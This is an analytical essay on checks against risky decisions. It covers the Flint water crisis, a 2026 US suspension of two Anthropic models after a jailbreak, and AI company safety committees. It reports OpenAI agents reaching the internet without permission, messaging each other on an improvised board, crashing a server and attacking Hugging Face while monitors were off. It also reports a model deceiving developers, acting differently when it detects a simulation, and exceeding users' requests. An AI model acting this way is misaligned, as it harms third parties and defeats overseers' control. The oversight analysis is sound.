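Flint's managers focused their caution on the city's budget. Suppose that returning to Detroit's water cost $1 million a month, roughly Ambrose's figure, and that staying on the river did $50 million of harm a month if the water was unsafe. Returning was then right if the chance that the water was unsafe exceeded 2%. A manager who counted the harm to residents at a tenth of its real value would wait until the chance exceeded 20%. Making this manager more determined to do the job as defined would have made the problem worse.

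Bias was only part of the problem, because MDEQ also kept assuring the managers that the water was safe. A manager who fully believed this would have kept using river water no matter how much weight he gave the harm. But after General Motors found the water too corrosive for engine parts, it is hard to see how anyone could have put the chance of a serious problem below 2% without independent tests. An elected mayor might also have trusted MDEQ, but the council's vote suggests that officials accountable to residents would have returned to Detroit's water at least six months earlier.

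A mandate to prevent the right harm does not guarantee a good result. The Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) was responsible for protecting drinking water, yet it settled for a lenient reading of the rules. The receivers in Holyoke and Southbridge had the same duty to improve learning as the receiver in Lawrence, but test scores fell in their districts. Takeovers have a better record on district finances, which suggests that outsiders do best at the task the state sends them to do. Debts may also be easier to fix from outside than teaching, since a state can pay them off directly.

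### Running a city and holding back a product

The poor average results of school takeovers are weak evidence that a body with only the power to stop things would do badly, since it would not have to recruit teachers in a small town or win over a hostile workforce. The wide variation in results is more relevant because it shows how much can depend on who is in charge, even under a single law.

Flint is a closer comparison. The crucial decision was whether to start using a new water source before anyone had shown it was safe, and Detroit's water was available as an alternative. A body that could only block the switch until the plant had corrosion control could have prevented most of the harm without knowing how to run a city. It would have needed enough expertise to question MDEQ's reading of the rules, and a duty to put residents' health ahead of the savings.

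## The US government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the government's first use of export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Unlike Flint's emergency managers, the officials only had to decide whether to stop something, not run it, but they made that decision in about a day.

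### From release to return

Anthropic had introduced an earlier version of Mythos in April and considered it too good at hacking to release to the general public. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms and later to about 40 more. The firms were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals did.

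The two models released on June 9 shared one underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Events then moved quickly:

1. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Such a bypass is known as a jailbreak. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials as well, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
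2. On the afternoon of June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.
3. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.
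4. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed blocked, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.
5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

There was no agreed trigger. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for testing advanced models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials therefore chose the condition for stopping a model at the same time as they decided that Fable 5 had met it.

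The government also had to use a power designed for another purpose. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the model never leaves the company's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that recent regulations suggest such use is not an export.

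### The charge of recklessness

The administration blames Anthropic for the suspension. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, wrote that a highly credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government reluctantly imposed the controls. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

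*They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that one official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". According to *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), Sacks said that Anthropic had always insisted that safety must come first, but put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" when that became expensive.

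Anthropic disputes much of this. It says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, and a source close to the company denies that Anthropic refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the withdrawal, called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it revealed minor. The statement also noted that the company had warned at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

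The official charge has some force because Anthropic was judging its own safeguards while preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to play down a fault. Officials who could not evaluate a technical report in an afternoon had to rely partly on how the company reacted. A developer that paused the model for a weekend to investigate would have reassured them more than one that said there was nothing to fix.

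Releasing a model is reckless if the expected harm clearly exceeds the benefits. A known chance of minor jailbreaks doesn't make a release reckless by itself, or every developer would be reckless. The administration has not published evidence that the expected harm clearly exceeded the benefits in this case.

### How well informed the decision was

In the letter, Lutnick cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why he thought this likely. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

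Officials may know a lot that they don't explain, especially if the information is secret. But the power to stop a model is less useful if they don't describe the fault, because the developer then can't repair it. Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had alarmed the government.

Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

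Anthropic was defending its own product when it reported these results, but some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that models like Mythos are very good at hacking but "not uniquely good".

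Officials responded by telling Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the level Mythos had set. On this view, the flaws Amazon's researchers found mattered less than the discovery of a gap in the safeguards around an unusually dangerous system.

Such a gap is less worrying if similar gaps are common in models with no serious hole. Suppose 1% of models with safeguards like these have a serious hole, and researchers find a minor jailbreak within days in 90% of those models and 45% of the others. Among 1,000 models, they would find one in 9 of the 10 with a serious hole and about 446 of the 990 without. Finding a minor jailbreak would therefore raise the chance of a serious hole from 1% to about 2%. If researchers found minor jailbreaks equally often in both groups, finding one would not change the chance at all. Anthropic's claim that every safeguard in the industry has such gaps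 is therefore central to its case.

The government had people who could assess the safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment covered the old safeguards, which were in place on June 12, the department's own testers had few objections to them.

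Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and said no such review was required. The department has not disclosed what CAISI had concluded by June 12, so it is unclear whether officials acted without waiting for their experts' assessment or had one and have not released it.

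Critics thought the underlying problem was a lack of preparation and expertise. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained of "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). CISA, the main civilian cybersecurity agency, had lost more than a third of its staff. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) had reported in April that the agency could not use Mythos. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that the Treasury, which was leading much of the response, lacked the expertise to manage AI risks across the government.

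Khan and the Brennan Center also criticize the administration on other matters, but Dean Ball, who served in it briefly, was as harsh. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration did not seem to know what safeguards would satisfy it. More staff would help assess a jailbreak, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

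### Whether 18 days was too long

Officials had not seen the later test results on June 12, so those results cannot settle whether the officials were too cautious that day. They did know that only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5, and they had reason to fear Mythos. On June 11, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Security Affairs, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*). An official later told the Associated Press that this was a testing exercise that the intelligence agencies ran with Anthropic (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

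Officials also distrusted the company. Anthropic had given them a list of 111 organisations that would receive the earlier Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic cut off the firm's access when officials asked. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The newspaper may therefore not be a neutral source on what caused the suspension.

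Albergotti reports another suspicion, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. If officials had good evidence of this access, their estimate of the risk should have been much higher than an outsider's.

The length of the hold matters as much as the decision to impose one. Suppose each day without the models does 1 unit of harm, and a serious hole would lead to 500 units if the models stayed available. A two-day hold to study the report does 2 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a serious hole is above 2/502, or about 0.4%. An 18-day hold does 18 units of harm, so the chance must be above 18/518, or about 3.5%. At the 2% chance from the earlier example, officials should have held the models for two days but not for 18.

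A higher estimate of harm could justify the whole suspension. If a serious hole would lead to 2,000 units of harm, the cut-off for an 18-day hold falls to about 0.9%. An official who had just heard about the classified systems might reasonably have chosen that estimate. But Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, and if two days of joint study found nothing worse than the original report, officials should have lowered their estimate of the risk, which would have weakened the case for continuing. The talks ended on June 16 with the controls still in place.

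According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. A party that really required this would have a cut-off of zero and hold every advanced model forever. The officials eventually accepted much less.

The number of agencies involved may have prolonged the hold. By June 27 several had concluded that Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Requiring every agency to agree can delay a safe model even if none of them is especially timid. If five agencies must all approve, and each independently clears a safe model 90% of the time, all five will clear it only 59% of the time.

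Part of the excess came from the legal tool. People familiar with the decision told Axios that the government had used a blunt instrument instead of a scalpel. The jailbreak affected Fable 5's safeguards, but the letter also covered Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Worry about foreign access explains that choice better than the jailbreak does. A ban on foreigners was also poorly suited to preventing hacking, because American criminals could still have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to tell foreign users from American ones.

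Hostility towards Anthropic might also explain the severity of the suspension. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let its models control autonomous weapons or carry out domestic mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. If officials set a lower threshold for acting against a company they dislike, more technical knowledge will not correct that bias. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and two weeks later the government also restricted a model from OpenAI, with which it had better relations.

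On the public evidence, a pause of a few days was reasonable, but the suspension went on too long. Secret evidence of Chinese access could change that judgement, but it would be odd for the government to have had such evidence and withheld it from the company that could have acted on it.

### What the suspension cost and what it produced

The order harmed some of the people it was supposed to protect. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One (2026), although they may have kept earlier versions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction could hurt defenders and slow software repairs. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Politicians in France and Britain cited the suspension as a reason not to depend on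 American AI.

Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, which limited the damage. Anthropic probably lost more than its customers did. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers must recover their costs in the few months before rivals overtake a new model. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up 15% of it.

The suspension may also reduce trust, since a developer that expects its test results to lead to a ban has less reason to share them.

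The suspension led to a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which an older model answers instead. Anthropic was already blocking many harmless requests on purpose, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones, and the reported jailbreak had let through only requests in that margin. By the company's account, then, the repair's immediate effect was mostly to block more harmless requests. It may still be worth having if the wider margin stops a serious jailbreak later.

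The company also proposed a scale that would score jailbreaks on four criteria. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for narrow targets | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
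| Ease of discovery | It requires specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion. A common scale might have shortened the argument on June 12, when the two sides had no shared way to describe the finding. But the scale doesn't set the score at which a government should act, and the companies drafting it would all prefer that score to be high.

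Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work with the government's evaluators, and it would supply computing power for the evaluators' research. The government should therefore know more about a model before its release, when a hold is less disruptive. The arrangement also makes the evaluators more dependent on the company they are evaluating.

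### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and an unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request. The government cleared a broad launch around July 8, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

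This hold was shorter than the one on Anthropic's models. It was also gentler, because nobody lost a model they were already using and selected partners could start work while testing continued. OpenAI had formally agreed to the hold, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't agree. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

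The administration reportedly finished its framework for that process in early August but did not publish it. As of early November, officials were still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, a technology news site. Secrecy removes most of the benefit that a strict reviewer might bring. A developer can build the safeguards before asking for approval if it knows which tests its model must pass. Otherwise it has to guess, or put its effort into staying on good terms with officials.

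Secrecy also makes bias hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the same power to favour a company in which his family has invested, or to give one political party early access to a new model. Published standards would let outsiders compare a decision with the rule, though they would not make such favouritism impossible.

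### The NSA and research on cryptography

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages secret. The agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. Both companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

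The NSA has expertise in this subject, since making and breaking codes is its main business. Its interests are more of a concern. The agency protects American systems, but it also reads foreign messages, and a weakness that few people know about can help it read them.

Suppose further research would prevent 100 units of harm by helping defenders and cause 80 by helping attackers. It should go ahead, because it would prevent 20 more units of harm than it caused. But if it also led foreign targets to adopt stronger codes, the NSA might lose intelligence worth 30 units and prefer to stop the research. Americans who benefit from that intelligence might agree, while people elsewhere would mostly want the research to continue.

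The request does not prove that the agency was thinking this way, because anyone worried about attackers might also want a pause until banks and governments had replaced the weak cryptography. On December 2 the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up that replacement. Both motives lead to the same request, so it is impossible to tell from the request alone which was stronger.

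In their joint statement of December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

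### Proposals for a lawful power to stop

Few critics of the June suspension object to the government having the power to stop a model. Rozenshtein notes that days before the suspension, Amodei himself had written that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found it unacceptably risky. Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Warner called for a legal framework with clear and consistent standards.

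The Center for American Progress proposes that any power to restrict a model be temporary, that the government disclose how it uses the power, and that the courts, and perhaps Congress, be able to overrule it. These measures would mainly address excess caution and favouritism. Disclosure would also expose weak technical reasoning, but it wouldn't supply better reasoning. A short, renewable time limit would help more than court review, which might come too late because a case could easily take longer than the 18 days that Fable 5 was blocked.

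Legislators have since taken up the idea of a lawful power to stop AI. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons committee report, proposes one. Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. A permanent regulator could build the expertise that officials seem to have lacked in June.

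The proposals differ more in how they would handle caution. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a hesitant regulator would keep models off the market, as with new drugs. Prior approval suits a danger that nobody could reverse after release, but a regulator short of skilled staff would wrongly hold some models back.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could follow a model's development rather than having to judge it in one afternoon. This is the proposals' most direct remedy for ignorance. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, which might make them too lenient.

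The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. A developer that expected to pay for more of the harm would choose a cut-off closer to the right one, leaving a cautious regulator less to correct. This liability might not cover cases like Amazon's, in which a person deliberately misuses a model.

Another part of the draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. A mistaken limit could hold back many harmless models at once, so the government would need much stronger evidence to impose one than to suspend a single product. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would decide for itself how cautious to be.

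Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, officials who wanted to stop a model before mid-2028 would probably have to rely on the voluntary process or another letter like Lutnick's.

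## Safety committees, trusts and outside reviewers at AI companies

The Commerce Department had to use a power over exports to stop Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic also have standing bodies meant to keep them to their missions, and outsiders check some of the companies' safety claims. Few of these bodies can stop a release, and all depend heavily on what the company tells them.

### What OpenAI's committee can and cannot do

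OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 to advise the full board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the four directors who led it. That September, the board gave the committee oversight of how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General preserved this oversight when the company reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments to Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

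The SSC can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow, but nothing in the agreement lets it release a model that management wants to hold back. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

Because management proposes the release, it shares the blame if the SSC lets a harmful model through, but the SSC alone takes the blame if it holds back a harmless one. Members who worry about their reputations may therefore be more lenient than people expect of a safety committee.

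To limit the influence of money, the agreement bars SSC members and the directors of the business from considering stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security. They may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They can still weigh the benefits of a release, since a useful model may serve the mission.

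Suppose, as before, that a wrong release does 99 units of harm and a wrong hold does 1, but that 0.4 of that falls on shareholders. A committee that followed the rule would count only the other 0.6, so its cut-off would be 0.6/99.6, or about 0.6%, instead of 1%. This mild bias towards caution does much less harm than the bias of a developer that releases models with a risk of up to 9%.

The nonprofit owns about 26% of the business, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion that it could have spent on medical research, for example. A director might sincerely argue that protecting this money serves the mission. It is unclear whether the rule permits that argument, since the nonprofit is also a stockholder.

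### Two requests for delay

The best evidence of how the SSC uses its power is the May 2026 testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter. He said that, besides making the two formal requests for delay, the committee had often delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee's judgement, or that the committee asked only for delays that management didn't mind. Kolter was testifying in *Musk v. Altman*, where showing that its nonprofit had real control helped OpenAI. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made its two requests. Outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stops models too often or too rarely without knowing how many it reviewed and how risky they were.

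Time and staff seem to be bigger problems than expertise. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI safety and model robustness, and he was head of its machine learning department when he joined the board, according to OpenAI. But all the members are part-time. Not For Private Gain, whose members have criticised the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff to help oversee the business, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the business, testified that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

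The agreement entitles the nonprofit to more help than this. The business must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The board could probably get the SSC a team of engineers by asking. But nearly all of its members also sit on the board of the business, and engineers on loan might be reluctant to criticise managers they would later work for again.

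### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

1. In May, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, but did not understand the significance.
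2. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
3. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its tests of the models' hacking abilities three days later.
4. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, in which they stole internal credentials and copied private code.
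5. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

It is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The agreement lets the SSC's chair attend all board and committee meetings of the business and see any safety information the board receives. But if the engineers who noticed the message board never told the directors, these rights would not have helped him. As with the clogged air monitors at Davis-Besse, the people who saw the warning signs did not recognise them as warnings, so they had little reason to report them.

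The committee would also have struggled to investigate by itself. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks. Part-time directors cannot do that much review without staff or good software.

The power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because the company was still training and testing the models. The SSC also has a right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it. If this right covers internal tests, the committee could have insisted on better monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. If the right covers only releases, it applies too late to prevent harm during testing.

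OpenAI says the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident, so the committee may have to judge whether it should have asked more questions itself. This is a good reason to have an outside investigation as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published a brief one in August, but it covered the agents' behaviour, not the committee's.

### Releasing a model rated Critical

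Less than three weeks after disclosing the attack, OpenAI reached one of its own triggers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restarted a large training run on August 28 and released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the company had significantly strengthened its protections.

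The trigger worked in that OpenAI noticed it and slowed down, but the Preparedness Framework did not specify which safeguards a Critical model needed. OpenAI had promised to add them before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that the company improvised them at the time of need instead.

This made the SSC's job harder. The committee had to judge whether new safeguards were good enough, with a launch approaching and little or no staff. If the framework had listed the safeguards in advance, the committee could have checked whether each was in place.

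In later simulations by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so these results don't show how often it would do the same in real use. They also don't prove that the release was a mistake, because that depends on how much good the model does.

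### A more worried member

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led research at OpenAI until 2021 on making AI systems do what people intend. He then founded a nonprofit research group and worked on testing AI models for the US government. He attends meetings of the business's board as an observer, without a vote. The agreement with California required the nonprofit to have, by late October, a second director who served only on its own board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet this condition.

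Christiano is unusually worried about AI risk for a company director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that AI companies should stop work on algorithms "right now".

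These numbers concern the whole industry, so they don't measure the risk of any particular release, but they suggest how widely reasonable members could disagree. Suppose a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a needless hold. A member who thinks a release adds one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe expects releasing the model to do about 100 times as much harm as holding it. A member who thinks it adds one in ten million expects releasing it to do about a tenth as much harm as holding it. They disagree about the facts, even if they care equally about everyone affected. If one of them is wrong, the error is a failure of competence rather than a sign of bias, but past releases are unlikely to show which member is wrong.

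Adding a very cautious member changes a committee's decisions less than one might expect. Suppose three votes are enough to halt a release, and the four existing members would stop a model at risks above 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. The committee stops any model with a risk above 2%, because at least three members then vote to stop it. A fifth member who would stop a model at risks above 0.1% lowers the committee's cut-off to 1%. The cut-off would still be 1% if the new member wanted to stop every model.

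Christiano may have more influence through what he notices and asks. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser with a different opinion works harder to find evidence because he expects it to persuade others. Christiano's knowledge of how companies train models should also help the committee ask about problems that nobody has put in a board paper.

Christiano's appointment gave the SSC an expert, but the government's CAISI can no longer use him for some of its most important work. He remained an adviser there but will take no part in matters concerning OpenAI or in any evaluations of models.

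### When management is the more cautious party

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and work on these problems in later versions.

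The decision was commercially awkward because it came a day before the company's annual developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considers the suggestion that OpenAI was seeking publicity, but points out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". It is unclear whether the SSC took part, so management may have been cautious before the committee had to be.

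A developer's incentives can change quickly. The developer in the earlier example bore all the loss from delay but only a tenth of the harm, so it released models with a risk of up to 9.2%. Suppose a scandal such as the Hugging Face attack makes it expect to bear half the harm from its next failure. Its cut-off falls to 1/(49.5 + 1), or about 2%. If it also bears only 0.4 of the loss from a hold, because the rest falls on customers, the cut-off falls to 0.4/(49.5 + 0.4), or about 0.8%. That is below the best cut-off of 1%, so the developer is now slightly too cautious.

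If that happened at OpenAI, the SSC could do nothing about it. The more likely danger is that management will become less cautious once the scandal passes, which is when a committee with a lasting duty to the mission is most useful. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but argues that no private company should make it. He worries that rivals that are behind will be tempted to ignore their own safety concerns.

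### Whether a board can make its decision stick

A committee's power also depends on whether people comply with its decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

The board had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, not the real authority. The company was worth much less without the people who made it work, as a firm is without its founder in Hart and Moore's model, so the board could keep Altman out only by risking the loss of many of them. The board had also given the public no detailed reasons for the dismissal, which made it harder to win employees over.

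An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns, led to Altman's dismissal, though the episode is often taken as a test of whether a safety-minded board can restrain an AI company. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened. The directors might have won more support if they had dismissed Altman over a specific danger they could describe, or they might have lost anyway.

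Delaying a model is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive, because employees keep their jobs and their leader, and the company can still release the model later. This may be why Kolter met no pushback. The 2023 episode is a better guide to what would happen if management defied the SSC. The nonprofit's board would then have to threaten to replace the directors of the business, and it could face another revolt.

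Under the agreement, the committee has legal backing that the 2023 board lacked, because California's attorney general could take OpenAI to court in San Francisco if it ignored a halt. But the agreement does not specify when the committee should order a halt, so a committee that never ordered one would not obviously be in breach.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

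The trust has no clear say over releases. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions. Even if the board does decide, the trust can influence it only by choosing or replacing directors. Replacing a director after an argument about a release would probably take longer than the release.

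Suppose a dangerous model does come before the board, and the three directors the founders chose want to release it. Each of the trust's four directors has an 80% chance of voting to stop it. All four must vote that way, and if they judge independently, there is only about a 41% chance that they will. A separate committee of five equally good judges, deciding by majority, would stop the model 94% of the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because directors discuss their decisions and the founders' directors may also vote to stop the release. Even so, a slim majority on a board is a weak substitute for a committee with its own power to halt a release.

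The trust has more influence over the company's general direction, because directors also supervise the chief executive. The trust also depends heavily on its trustees, and Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which he says could either preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

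### Reviewers who can only report

METR cannot stop a release, but it can say publicly whether a company's safety claims are convincing. It has reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research and development (R&D).

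METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report under different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the risk that a model would pursue goals its developer did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again covered automated research.

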